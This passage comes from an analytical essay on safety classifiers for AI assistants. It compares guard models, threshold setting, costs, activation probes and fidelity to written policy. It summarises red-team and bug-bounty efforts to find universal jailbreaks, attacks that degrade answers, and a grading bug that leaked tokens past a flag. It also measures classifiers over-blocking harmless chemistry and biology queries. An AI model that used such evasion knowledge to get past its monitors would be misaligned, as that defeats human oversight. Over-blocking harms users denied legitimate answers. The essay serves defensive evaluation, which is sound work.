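The training loss falls to zero once the text with the other label is at least 1 unit farther from the reference text than the text with the same label is. A small neural network then assigns a category to each embedding. The guard reached an F1 of 0.89 on the Aegis test data, equal to NVIDIA's 43-billion-parameter guard. But Zheng and colleagues' test set was probably easier, because they had removed the ambiguous "Needs Caution" texts, which NVIDIA had counted as unsafe. This left them with 1,037 texts instead of 1,199.

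*JurEE not Judges* (Nasrabadi, 2024) describes JurEE, a set of encoders trained for a banking chatbot on conversations from an Australian bank, public datasets and synthetic variations of both. The encoders sort messages into six classes, such as banking questions, complaints and attacks on the system, and give each risk a probability, for which the operator can set a threshold. JurEE scored an F1 of 0.92, against 0.59 for GPT-4o working from a prompt, but it had the advantage of training on about 41,000 examples with a mix of classes similar to the test set's. F1 kept improving as training examples were added, with the largest gain between 1,000 and 10,000.

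In both projects, a single classifier covering every kind of harm did better than a set of specialists. In Nasrabadi's comparison, six small encoders reached an F1 of 0.89, and a single, somewhat larger one reached 0.91 with less than a quarter of their total parameters. Zheng and colleagues got 84.7% accuracy from seven separate encoders and 88.1% from one that learned all the categories together. The pharmacy therefore probably doesn't need separate models for relatives and missed tablets.

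More recent projects use newer encoders. *JavelinGuard* (2025) put five kinds of classifier on top of ModernBERT, an updated BERT that accepts longer texts, to detect jailbreaks and instructions hidden in a prompt. The versions built on ModernBERT-large have around 400 million parameters. *GLiGuard* (2026) judges prompts and answers, identifies 14 categories of harm and detects 11 jailbreak strategies in a single pass. Its developers claim that it competes with decoders 23 to 90 times larger. *GLiNER Guard* (2026), a separate project, combines safety classification with detection of personal data. The paper places compact encoders between narrow classifiers and large language models, and proposes using them as a first check on all traffic.

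These small models still depend on the quality of their labels. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) trained encoders on 563,216 prompt-answer pairs, which seven automated judges labelled by majority vote. Agreement among the judges was only 0.23 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then kept only the answers that all seven judges called safe or at least five called harmful, which left about 307,000 pairs and raised kappa to 0.805.

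Agreement was bound to rise because the data had been selected for agreement. Filtering removes many wrong labels, but it also removes the borderline cases from which a classifier learns where the boundary lies. Jeon and colleagues train on both the full and the filtered data to see which effect matters more. However, their test labels each answer by whether the prompt was harmful, so a classifier that correctly labels a refusal of a harmful request as safe is counted as wrong.

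### Choosing the threshold

If a classifier's scores were true probabilities, the threshold would follow from how bad each kind of error is. Suppose the pharmacy considers missing a request for a personal dose nine times as bad as wrongly blocking a question. Blocking a message that is forbidden with probability *p* then has an expected harm of 1 − *p*, and allowing it has an expected harm of 9*p*. The two are equal at *p* = 0.1, so the pharmacy should block any message with a higher probability.

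But scores learned from generated data aren't true probabilities in live traffic. Half of the pharmacy's training examples are forbidden, compared with 200 of its 10,000 weekly messages. Even if the classifier fits its training data perfectly, and the messages within each class look the same in training as in live traffic, a live message that scores 0.5 has only a 2% chance of being forbidden. Under the same assumptions, a true probability of 0.1 corresponds to a score of about 0.84. Generated messages also differ from real ones in other ways, which no formula corrects.

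Sharma and colleagues avoid the problem by setting thresholds from measured error rates. They try many combinations of input and output thresholds and choose the one that catches the most attacks in their jailbreak dataset, provided that the whole system stays within these limits:

- on ChatGPT conversations with several turns from WildChat, it wrongly blocks at most 0.5 percentage points more than the unguarded assistant refuses
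- on single-turn WildChat messages, its total false-positive rate is at most 5%
- on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models often refuse, it adds at most 5 percentage points

For the pharmacy, the same procedure might produce these results, with limits of 0.5% on ordinary messages and 5% on questions about the leaflet.

| Input threshold | Output threshold | Personal doses stopped | Ordinary messages blocked | Leaflet questions blocked |
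|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 97% | 1.4% | 9% |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 94% | 0.4% | 7% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 91% | 0.3% | 4% |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 88% | 0.2% | 3% |

Only the last two rows meet both limits, and the third stops more requests than the fourth, so the pharmacy would choose 0.9 and 0.5. If it accepted blocking 7% of leaflet questions, it would choose the second row and stop 94%. If it had tested only ordinary messages, it would also have chosen the second row, but without knowing how many leaflet questions would be blocked.

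The choice of test data therefore matters as much as the limits. Sharma and colleagues don't say whether they used the attacks held out from training to choose the thresholds. If they did, the reported detection rate would be too high, though probably not by much, because they had only two numbers to adjust.

A system that sets a separate threshold for each type of harm also needs to be checked as a whole. ShieldGemma's overall score is its highest score for any single harm type. If the classifiers for six harm types each had a 1% false-positive rate, and their errors were independent, the combined classifier would wrongly flag 5.9% of harmless texts.

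*Constitutional Classifiers++* uses a stricter limit and sets the threshold so that the classifier flags 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Measuring such a low rate takes a lot of data. If a classifier flags 10 of 10,000 harmless conversations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%. The right threshold also depends on what happens to a flagged message. When Anthropic puts a classifier that uses little compute in front of a more accurate one, it gives the first a much lower threshold, because a flag there leads only to a second check.

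### The number missing from the policy

Anthropic's published chemical-weapons constitution does not include the limit under which blocking 0.5% more WildChat conversations is acceptable and blocking 1% more is not. Yet that limit determines whether some chemistry students get an answer. Anthropic's prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, partly because the developers favoured robustness when they set its thresholds, and a reader could not have predicted that from the constitution alone.

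Google and Astroware AI leave much of the choice of threshold to whoever deploys their models. *ShieldGemma* returns probabilities so that users can choose their own thresholds, and Astroware AI expects deployers of *HaloGuard 1.0* to apply different thresholds to the same scores in a consumer chatbot and a research tool. The risk tiers in HaloGuard's constitution give some guidance but no error rates.

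A developer can write the limits down. The pharmacy could add this to its rule:

> The classifier should wrongly block no more than 1 in 200 ordinary messages and 1 in 20 questions about a leaflet. Within those limits, it should stop as many requests for a personal dose as possible.

The person who sets the threshold can follow these sentences as instructions, and customers and pharmacists can use them to object to the numbers as well as to the rule. The generator can't write examples from them, and the classifier can't learn them.

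## What the trained classifier costs to run and how much it blocks

Anthropic's 2025 results come from two versions of its system, and neither version had all the favourable results. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the prototype, meaning a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question in a field. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. The later version refused very little extra traffic, but Sharma and colleagues tested it mainly on automatically composed attacks, not on people trying to break it.

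| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Model behind the classifiers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Main test | People, for an estimated 3,000 hours or more | Automated attacks |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Over 95% of attacks blocked, against 14% without classifiers |
| Refusals on Claude.ai | About 44% of traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |

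### Attacks on the prototype

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack the prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying people to find security flaws. About 183 took part actively, trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions for up to $15,000 a report. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), based on usage logs and participants' own accounts of their hours.

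A language model graded each answer against a list of key points from an unguarded model's answers. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well as the unguarded model's. None of the 113 reports met that threshold on all ten questions, though nine met it on more than six. When answers had to match the unguarded model's level of detail, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and no participant succeeded on more than six across all their reports.

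The grading may have overstated the strength of the attacks in some ways and understated it in others. The highest-scoring reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading, so many of their answers were less useful than their scores suggest. But participants earned the reward once their answers had half the detail, so they had little reason to seek more.

One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but a programming error had let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed the error.

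Sharma and colleagues tested a random tenth of the participants' prompts to see how much protection the classifiers added beyond Claude's safety training. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against Claude alone, 2% with the input classifier and 0.5% with both classifiers.

The researchers also used the best participant's results to estimate how much the classifiers would hinder a long weapons project. They assumed an attacker gets a fully detailed answer for 60% of the steps and half the detail for the rest. A step succeeds 95% of the time with full detail and 50% of the time with half. The average chance of success per step is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, compared with 0.95 for an unguarded model. Over 50 steps, this reduces the chance of success to (0.77/0.95)⁵⁰, or about 1/36,000, of the unguarded chance. The researchers' own simulation gives a median reduction of about 100,000-fold.

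The huge reduction depends on the attacker having only one try at each step. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who notices a failed step and asks again can recover, and they present the model as an illustration.

### The later version and the public demonstration

In the automated test, attacks succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The 86% is far higher than the 14% in the prototype's test because the researchers kept only attacks that worked on a helpful-only model. Neither figure measures how often ordinary attackers succeed.

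Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or 19 conversations. Sharma and colleagues describe the rise as not statistically significant. But if these are 19 extra blocks in the same 5,000 conversations, the classifiers clearly caused some refusals, and the rise is between about 0.23 and 0.59 points after allowing for sampling error. People who ask about chemistry are also blocked more often.

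The rise would be larger for a policy that covers more subjects. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader subject, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai was about 1.74%, far below the prototype's refusal rate. The improved classifiers also stopped more of the sampled attacks, although nobody had designed those attacks to beat the improved classifiers.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a week. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. According to Sharma and colleagues, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. The researchers judged one of the four strategies a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case.

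The public found a universal jailbreak in a week, which the prototype's attackers had not done in two months of comparable total effort. The prototype refused almost half of all traffic, which may explain part of the difference. The demonstration also gave attackers quick feedback from an automated grader, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could have investigated suspicious users and retrained the classifiers. The result still shows that the 2025 method is not proof against universal jailbreaks.

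### Comparing it with a prompted model

A developer could skip training and ask a capable model whether each text is harmful. Sharma and colleagues tested three such prompted classifiers, all using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One gave its verdict directly, another reasoned in writing first, and the third had 32 examples from the training data in its prompt. The trained Haiku classifiers blocked more attacks than any of the prompted ones, added fewer refusals and cost less.

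In a separate experiment, adding more examples to the prompt generally improved the prompted classifier, but it still didn't match the smaller trained one. The researchers chose examples that the classifier got wrong without help, half of them harmful and half harmless.

However, these baselines only partly test a policy-reading classifier. The prompted input classifier that gave its verdict directly used the same template as the trained one, and that template left out the constitution's long list of permitted subjects. A prompted model with the full constitution might have blocked fewer harmless questions. Newer models might also do better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which dates from 2024.

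### What one exchange costs

The published 23.7% increase in running costs is calculated from token counts and Anthropic's prices. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges on Claude.ai, the average input had 19,323 tokens and the average answer had 607. The input classifier processes the input and generates one token, and the output classifier processes the answer and generates no tokens.

Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Haiku* lists the model at $0.80 per million input tokens and $4 per million output tokens. Anthropic cut these prices from $1 and $5 in December 2024 (Willison, 2024, *Claude 3.5 Haiku price drops by 20%*), shortly before Sharma and colleagues published. The table assumes prices of $3 and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

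| | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost per exchange | Share of the assistant's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19,323 | 607 | $0.067 | 100% |
| Two trained Haiku classifiers | 19,930 | 1 | $0.016 | 24% |
| Two prompted Sonnet classifiers, verdict only | 19,930 | 2 | $0.060 | 89% |
| Two prompted Sonnet classifiers with written reasoning | 19,930 | 483 | $0.067 | 100% |

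Before rounding, the trained classifiers add 23.8% to the running cost. This differs from the published figure by 0.1 percentage points, so the assumed Sonnet price is probably right. With Haiku's old price, the result would be 29.7%. The prototype used classifiers built from Sonnet, so it would have added about 89% at these prices.

The trained classifiers cost less than the prompted ones because Haiku is cheaper than Sonnet. Leaving the policy out of the prompt saves nothing in this calculation, which assumes that the system stores and reuses a fixed prompt and so counts it as free. A prompted Haiku would therefore cost almost exactly as much as a trained one. Training helps here because it makes the smaller model accurate enough to replace the larger one.

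Reusing a stored prompt still costs at least a tenth of the normal price, since Anthropic advertises savings of up to 90%. If the 32 examples came to 32,000 tokens, reading them at a tenth of Sonnet's price would add about one cent per classifier, or two cents per exchange. Including this cost would make the trained classifiers look better.

The percentage also depends on how long the inputs are compared with the answers. Claude.ai's inputs are about 32 times as long as its answers, and the classifiers' cost includes reading both. If the pharmacy's average message, including the earlier conversation, has 300 tokens and the average answer has 200, then at the same prices the assistant costs $0.0039 per exchange and the classifiers cost $0.0004. The classifiers add only about 10% because writing is expensive for the assistant and they write very little.

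### Judging the answer in context

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026, describes how Anthropic rebuilt the system. Further attacks had got harmful answers past the older output classifier, though they often made Claude less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a graduate-level science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. The variation between attacks worried the researchers, because attackers could probably find methods that reduce the quality of the answers less.

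The new exchange classifier checks the user's message first, then the whole exchange as Claude writes. Anthropic found that its existing input classifiers could do this without special training. But the cost rose by 50% because a Haiku-sized model now had to check the answers too, which a smaller model had done before.

The next two designs reduced compute by using a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. The table shows how each design performed. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers scoring at least half as high as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight target questions.

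| Design | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a linear probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

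In the first cascade, the screening classifier uses about a third as much compute per exchange as the second-stage classifier and sends about 10% of exchanges on to that second stage. If the second-stage classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the whole system uses an average of 1/3 + 0.10, or about 0.43 units. Screening accounts for 77% of that, so the obvious way to save more compute was to make screening more efficient.

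### Reading the assistant's own activations

The final design screens with a linear probe on Claude's activations, the lists of numbers each layer of its network produces for every token. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds the results to get a score called a logit. A positive logit means the estimated probability of harm is above 50%.

The trained classifier takes very little computation to run. For an openly available model with 27 billion parameters, *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that the classifier needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

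During training, the probe averages its logits over 16 tokens so that one odd word can't stop an answer. In operation, it keeps a running average instead, which requires storing only one number. The loss favours the most informative tokens by giving each position *t* in the text a weight:

*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ/*τ*) / (the sum of exp(*z*/*τ*) over all positions)

Here *z*ₜ is the averaged logit, and Anthropic set *τ* to 1. If three positions in a harmful answer have logits of −3, −2 and 2, their weights are 0.7%, 1.8% and 97.6%, so the harmless opening adds little to the loss. In a harmless answer, the same formula makes a single confident false alarm account for most of the loss.

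Anthropic tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red teamers whose work had not been used in training. When the probe used activations from all of Claude's layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. It performed nearly as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and better than the smaller screening classifier, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests than either.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system calls the Haiku 4.5 classifier and combines their logits:

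final logit = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

If the probe gives a leaflet question a logit of 2 and the classifier gives it −3, their weighted combination is −0.25, or a probability of about 0.44. A system that blocks above 0.5 would allow the question, but the probe alone would have blocked it. Combining the two helps because their errors overlap less than those of two separate classifiers. However, the researchers chose the weights using the same data on which they reported the results, so the measured benefit is probably slightly too high.

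The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic and uses almost no compute itself, so the system uses about 0.055 units per exchange. The first cascade used 0.43 units, or 7.9 times as much, which matches the reported eightfold saving. The full saving is about 40-fold compared with Anthropic's own exchange classifier, or about 29-fold compared with the older pair. Part of that saving comes from updates to the second-stage classifier and its software rather than from the cascade and probe. Those updates alone reduced compute threefold.

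Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% added compute for Claude Opus 4 traffic. The pharmacy couldn't get this saving if it rented its assistant through an ordinary API, because it wouldn't have access to the activations. A probe is also tied to one assistant, so a developer who changes the assistant has to train a new probe.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* says little about training data. Anthropic generated the data from a constitution on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, following the 2025 method. For the probe in the experiments, it replaced the harmful and harmless labels with scores from a classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4, but the original labels worked about as well. Training the probe on more than about a quarter of the data didn't help. The researchers suggest that examples closer to real traffic, or written to teach the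 intended boundary, could improve the classifiers.

### How much the new figures prove

Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final design and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. Its vulnerability rate is the lowest in the table, but one discovery is too few for a firm comparison. At the older pair's rate, 198,000 queries would yield 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If discoveries were independent, they would yield one or none by chance about 12% of the time.

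Anthropic also used different assistants across the tests, replaced four of the eight questions after the first two tests, changed the rewards, and gave later participants sample questions with grading lists. Finding no universal jailbreak in such a programme is limited evidence that none exists. No participant found one for the cascade of two exchange classifiers, but experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

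Anthropic reports that refusals fell 87%, from the 2025 figure of 0.38% to 0.05% with the final design. But the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic when Anthropic rebuilt it for the new comparison. Most of the drop therefore came from something other than the new architecture, probably in part from the stricter limit Anthropic used to set the thresholds. The two intermediate designs refused even less than the final one.

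The 0.05% comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. It counts every flagged query, including any that broke the rules, so the false-positive rate must be somewhat lower. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the flags were correct.

### When violations are rare

Suppose that 1 exchange in 10,000 breaks the rules and that the classifier catches 95% of these. Anthropic doesn't publish the actual violation rate, and the 95% comes from the 2025 automated test and is assumed to hold for both systems. A million exchanges would include 100 violations, of which the classifier would catch 95.

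At a false-positive rate of 0.38%, it would also block about 3,800 harmless exchanges, so only 2.4% of its blocks would be correct. At a rate of 0.05%, it would block about 500, and 16% of its blocks would be correct. The next table repeats the calculation for other shares of violations, starting with the pharmacy's 200 in 10,000.

| Exchanges that break the rules | Correct blocks at a 0.38% false-positive rate | Correct blocks at a 0.05% false-positive rate |
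|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 (the pharmacy) | 84% | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 66% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.4% | 16% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% | 1.9% |

The published flag rate limits how common violations could have been in the Sonnet 4.5 traffic. If 1 exchange in 1,000 had broken the rules and the classifier had caught 95% of those, the flag rate would have been at least 0.095%, almost twice the rate Anthropic reports.

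A 95% detection rate also offers less protection than it seems to, because a determined attacker will rarely stop after one block. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have a better than 50% chance of at least one success in 14 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and getting one answer is far less than finding a universal jailbreak.

Repeated attempts also make attackers easier to identify. If false alarms were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.05%, an innocent user who sent 100 messages would have about a 1 in 50,000 chance of being blocked three or more times. An attacker who made ten attempts would almost certainly be blocked at least three times. Sharma and colleagues suggest watching for users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers. But false alarms cluster, so a chemistry student could also be blocked three times in an afternoon.

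### Use in 2026

Anthropic still uses the cascade, but not always with data generated from a constitution. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a probe that screens all traffic for cybersecurity content and a trained classifier that classifies what the probe escalates. Anthropic trained the classifiers on a collection of exchanges that broke its rules, variations of those exchanges that imitated jailbreaks, and attacks from automated red teaming. It gave more weight to long tasks in which Claude acts as an agent, because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse.

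These classifiers flagged every harmful example in Anthropic's own coverage test. But Anthropic chose a wide safety margin and expects them to block some harmless work. They block much less defensive programming than the classifiers on the previous model, Fable 5, but more than those on Claude Opus 5.

A developer can greatly change a classifier's refusal rate by changing the boundary set in its constitution, as Fable 5's biology classifier shows. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the classifier blocked almost all biology queries when the model launched. Anthropic then rewrote the constitution to describe permitted uses in detail and retrained the classifier, which reduced biology-related blocks by about 85%. Professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology still triggers the classifier.

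When a request to these models is blocked, the user often still gets an answer, though a weaker one. Fable 5 passes blocked biology questions to Claude Opus 5, and on most interfaces Fable 5.1 passes blocked cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 4.8. This makes a false alarm less harmful to the user, which supports a lower threshold for blocking.

A user may still have to pay for a request that is blocked by mistake. To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic charges for requests that its biology classifiers stop before Claude has written anything. It limits these charges to biology and two other categories, which it says have the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026.

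## How much of the policy the classifier has learned

A classifier can stop most attacks and block few ordinary messages while following a different rule from the one its developer wrote. Fidelity is how often the classifier's verdicts match those of careful readers applying the written policy. It is different from robustness to attack and from a benchmark score, and developers rarely measure it directly.

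Fidelity is an average over traffic, while robustness concerns texts someone has chosen because the classifier gets them wrong. Suppose the pharmacy's classifier agrees with its pharmacists on all 10,000 messages in a week but allows any dose request written backwards. Its measured fidelity is perfect, yet an attacker who discovers the flaw can get any dose request past the classifier. Anthropic's prototype had the opposite problem. It resisted attack well but refused almost half of Claude.ai traffic, most of which presumably had nothing to do with weapons.

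A benchmark score measures agreement with another organisation's labels. If the benchmark's policy and the pharmacy's policy differ on a tenth of the test prompts, a classifier that follows the pharmacy's policy perfectly scores 90% on the benchmark, while one that scores 100% misapplies the pharmacy's policy on a tenth of the prompts.

### Where the policy can get lost

A short derivation separates the ways a compiled classifier can depart from its policy. Let *h* be the classifier's verdict on a text, *y* the label the text was generated with, and *π* the verdict of careful readers. *S* stands for generated texts and *R* for real traffic, so *R*(*h* ≠ *π*) is the share of real traffic on which the classifier and readers disagree. The total variation distance, TV(*S*, *R*), is the largest difference between the shares of *S* and *R* that fall in any one set of texts. It is 0 when *S* and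 *R* are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common.

*R*(*h* ≠ *π*) ≤ *S*(*h* ≠ *π*) + TV(*S*, *R*)

*S*(*h* ≠ *π*) ≤ *S*(*h* ≠ *y*) + *S*(*y* ≠ *π*)

The top line holds because no set's share can differ by more than the total variation distance, and the texts on which the classifier and readers disagree form one such set. The bottom line holds because the label can't match both the classifier and the readers when they disagree. Together, the two lines give an upper limit with three parts.

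| Part | What it compares | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Test error, *S*(*h* ≠ *y*) | Classifier and labels, on generated texts | Score fresh generated texts |
| Label error, *S*(*y* ≠ *π*) | Labels and policy, on generated texts | Have careful readers relabel a sample |
| Traffic gap, TV(*S*, *R*) | Generated texts and real traffic | Compare generated texts with real ones |

For text, the traffic gap is usually too large for the limit to guarantee anything useful. Suppose the pharmacy's test error is 2% and 60 of its 4,000 labels are wrong, a label error of 1.5%. Half of its generated messages are forbidden but only 2% of real ones are, so the traffic gap is at least 48%. The limit on disagreement is then at least 51.5%, even though a classifier that allowed every message would disagree with the policy on only 2% of real traffic.

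Reweighting the generated messages so that 2% are forbidden removes that difference, but they can still differ from real messages in style. If a model shown equal numbers of generated and real messages can tell them apart with accuracy *a*, the traffic gap is at least 2*a* − 1. An accuracy of 90% wouldn't be surprising for messages full of typos and half-finished sentences, and it would mean a gap of at least 80%.

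A large gap doesn't imply many errors, since some differences, such as missing apostrophes, may not affect the verdict. The derivation shows that a test on held-out generated texts measures only the test error. Such a test can't reveal labelling errors that the training and test data share, or kinds of message that the generator never produces. Test error can even be low because the classifier has learned the label errors. If it blocks every leaflet question that the generator mislabelled, the test counts those verdicts as correct, even though the policy doesn't block those questions.

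### Advanced chemistry

The closest published measure of how faithfully Anthropic's later classifiers follow their constitution is the share of chemistry exam questions they wrongly blocked, which was 1.5% for MMLU and 26% for GPQA. Hardly any of these questions ask for content the constitution lists as harmful, so nearly all of the blocks contradict the written policy rather than reflect a disputed reading of it.

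The traffic gap may explain part of the difference, because the generator probably wrote few graduate-level questions. Limited knowledge of chemistry may also contribute, since larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors. But Sharma and colleagues compared sizes with robustness held at 20%, far below the 95% of attacks that the finished system blocked, and the benefit of size could differ at that system's thresholds.

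Exam questions also differ from what users usually ask, so Sharma and colleagues sampled 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 3.6% of them without any classifier, and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%. That is about nine times the 0.38-point increase on general Claude.ai traffic, so an average over all users hides most of the effect on people who ask about chemistry. The researchers describe the queries as benign, but they used a model to select them only by whether they concerned chemistry, so a few of the 34 blocks may have been correct.

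### Scores under somebody else's policy

*HaloGuard 1.0* compares its two models with eight guards from other developers on seven benchmarks. The table gives F1 scores out of 100. Its last column shows whether Astroware AI lists texts from the benchmark's collection among its training data sources.

| Benchmark | ShieldGemma 27B | Best guard from another developer | HaloGuard 0.8B | HaloGuard 4B | Related texts in HaloGuard's sources |
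|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 80.5 | 81.0 | 83.7 | 87.4 | No |
| Aegis | 69.0 | 91.4 | 86.7 | 88.0 | Yes |
| Aegis 2.0 | 71.6 | 86.8 | 87.9 | 89.2 | Yes |
| ToxicChat | 72.9 | 75.6 | 83.5 | 84.5 | Yes |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 84.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | No |
| HarmBench | 57.3 | 100 | 98.7 | 99.2 | No |
| WildGuardTest | 54.3 | 88.9 | 95.9 | 96.2 | Yes |

ShieldGemma's F1 of 54.3 on WildGuardTest could come from a poor model or from a good model with a narrower policy. If ShieldGemma made no false alarms, that score would mean it caught 37% of the prompts labelled harmful. A ShieldGemma that applied Google's rules perfectly would get the same score if only 37% of those prompts broke the rules.

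HarmBench provides some support for this explanation. It contains only harmful requests, so false alarms can't lower the score, and an F1 of 57.3 means that ShieldGemma caught 40% of them. HarmBench has categories for copyright and computer intrusion, which none of ShieldGemma's six definitions mention. *ShieldGemma* warns that benchmarks cover different harms and define the same harm differently.

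The reverse comparison supports the same conclusion. On Google's own test prompts, WildGuard scored 77.9 and ShieldGemma 27B scored 83.0. That gap of about 5 points is much smaller than the almost 35 points by which ShieldGemma trails WildGuard on WildGuard's test. One would expect this difference if WildGuard's policy covered most of ShieldGemma's but not the other way round.

The threshold may matter too. ShieldGemma's scores on OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat match those in Google's paper to the last digit, so Astroware AI probably copied them. Google reported the F1 at the best threshold for each benchmark and used OpenAI's definitions on OpenAI's benchmark. If Astroware AI ran the other benchmarks with one fixed threshold and Google's definitions, ShieldGemma was at a disadvantage on them.

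A different policy probably explains a large part of the low score, but the published figures don't show how large. Readers could find out by applying Google's definitions to the WildGuardTest prompts that ShieldGemma missed and counting only those that violate the definitions as real misses.

Berlin and Swanda show how much changing only the definition of a category can change a model's verdicts. They had GPT-5.4 label the same 392 HarmBench conversations under six definitions of each category, four of them from published taxonomies. For non-violent crime, the verdicts differed on 20.9% to 58.7% of conversations, depending on which two definitions were compared. For hate speech, where most definitions agree that the target must have a protected characteristic, the range was 0.3% to 2%. They also note that HarmBench has category names but no written criteria, so nobody can check whether a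 guard follows the benchmark's policy.

### HaloGuard's benchmark results

The smaller HaloGuard, with 0.8 billion parameters, averages 90.9 over the seven benchmarks, and the larger one averages 92.1. The best average from another developer's model is 87.0, from PolyGuard-Qwen, which has 7 billion parameters. The smaller HaloGuard's lead over a much larger model is a considerable result, if the scores reflect how it would perform elsewhere.

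HaloGuard's two largest leads are on ToxicChat and WildGuardTest, and Astroware AI had used texts related to both benchmarks as style examples and hard negatives. A classifier can learn a benchmark's style and its annotators' idea of harm from such texts, but neither would make it follow HaloGuard's constitution more closely.

Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, though. Both HaloGuard models trail the best guard on Aegis despite the related texts, and the larger one leads by 6.4 points on OpenAI Moderation without any related texts. The WildGuard model scores only 88.9 on WildGuardTest, even though both come from the same developers.

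The multilingual results have a similar weakness. PolyGuardPrompts, a benchmark in 17 languages, consists largely of translated WildGuard prompts, and *HaloGuard 1.0* lists 49,550 WildGuard records among its sources. The paper still calls the benchmark a true test on unfamiliar data because, it says, the two projects share no English source.

It also cites a second multilingual evaluation, on its own data, and describes it as reassuring that both give the smaller model an average F1 of 86.1. The two are almost certainly the same evaluation. Weighting each language group in the table by its number of languages in PolyGuardPrompts (English, three East Asian languages, Hindi, Arabic, ten European languages and Thai) reproduces the table's averages to within 0.1 points. If they are the same, the very high false-positive rates for "Indic" and "Southeast Asian" languages come only from Hindi and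 Thai, respectively.

This would also explain why the smaller model wrongly flags 4.3% of safe prompts on the seven English benchmarks but 22.1% on the English part of PolyGuardPrompts. Because a classifier's error rate can differ fivefold between two sets of prompts in the same language, a rate measured on one set is a poor substitute for a rate measured on real traffic.

Two tables give conflicting error rates for the larger model. One has a false-positive rate of 4.7% and a false-negative rate of 7.7%, and the other has 3.5% and 9.6%. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives and more false negatives, so the tables may describe one model at two thresholds, though Astroware AI doesn't say so. With 9,800 permitted messages a week, the pharmacy would wrongly block 343 at the lower false-positive rate and 461 at the higher one.

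### Judging the failures again

Astroware AI then checked 1,420 HaloGuard failures against its own constitution and classified 731 as benchmark mislabels, 648 as genuine errors by HaloGuard and 41 as ambiguous. Mislabels made up 77% of the failures where HaloGuard had allowed a prompt labelled harmful, but only 3% of those where it had blocked a prompt labelled safe.

Correcting the mislabels reduced the smaller model's false-negative rate from 9.5% to 3.1% and raised its F1 from 90.9 to 95.3. Some corrections are hard to dispute, because the benchmarks had labelled "Tell me a joke about men" and a request for twenty paraphrases of "I hate you" as harmful.

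A developer's own constitution is the right standard for measuring fidelity, but it doesn't allow a fair comparison between guards, because each competitor would also gain if its failures were judged by its own rules. The score of 95.3 therefore isn't comparable to the other guards' scores.

The larger problem is that Astroware AI reviewed only failures. HaloGuard and a benchmark can agree on a label that is wrong under the constitution, and a review of failures alone can't find those errors. Suppose a benchmark labels 5,000 prompts harmful and 5,000 safe, and HaloGuard has its reported error rates. It would block 4,525 of the prompts labelled harmful and 215 of those labelled safe. If 5% of those 4,525 were harmless jokes and paraphrases, HaloGuard would have made 226 more false alarms than the benchmark recorded, and its false-positive rate would be about 8% instead of the reported 4.3%.

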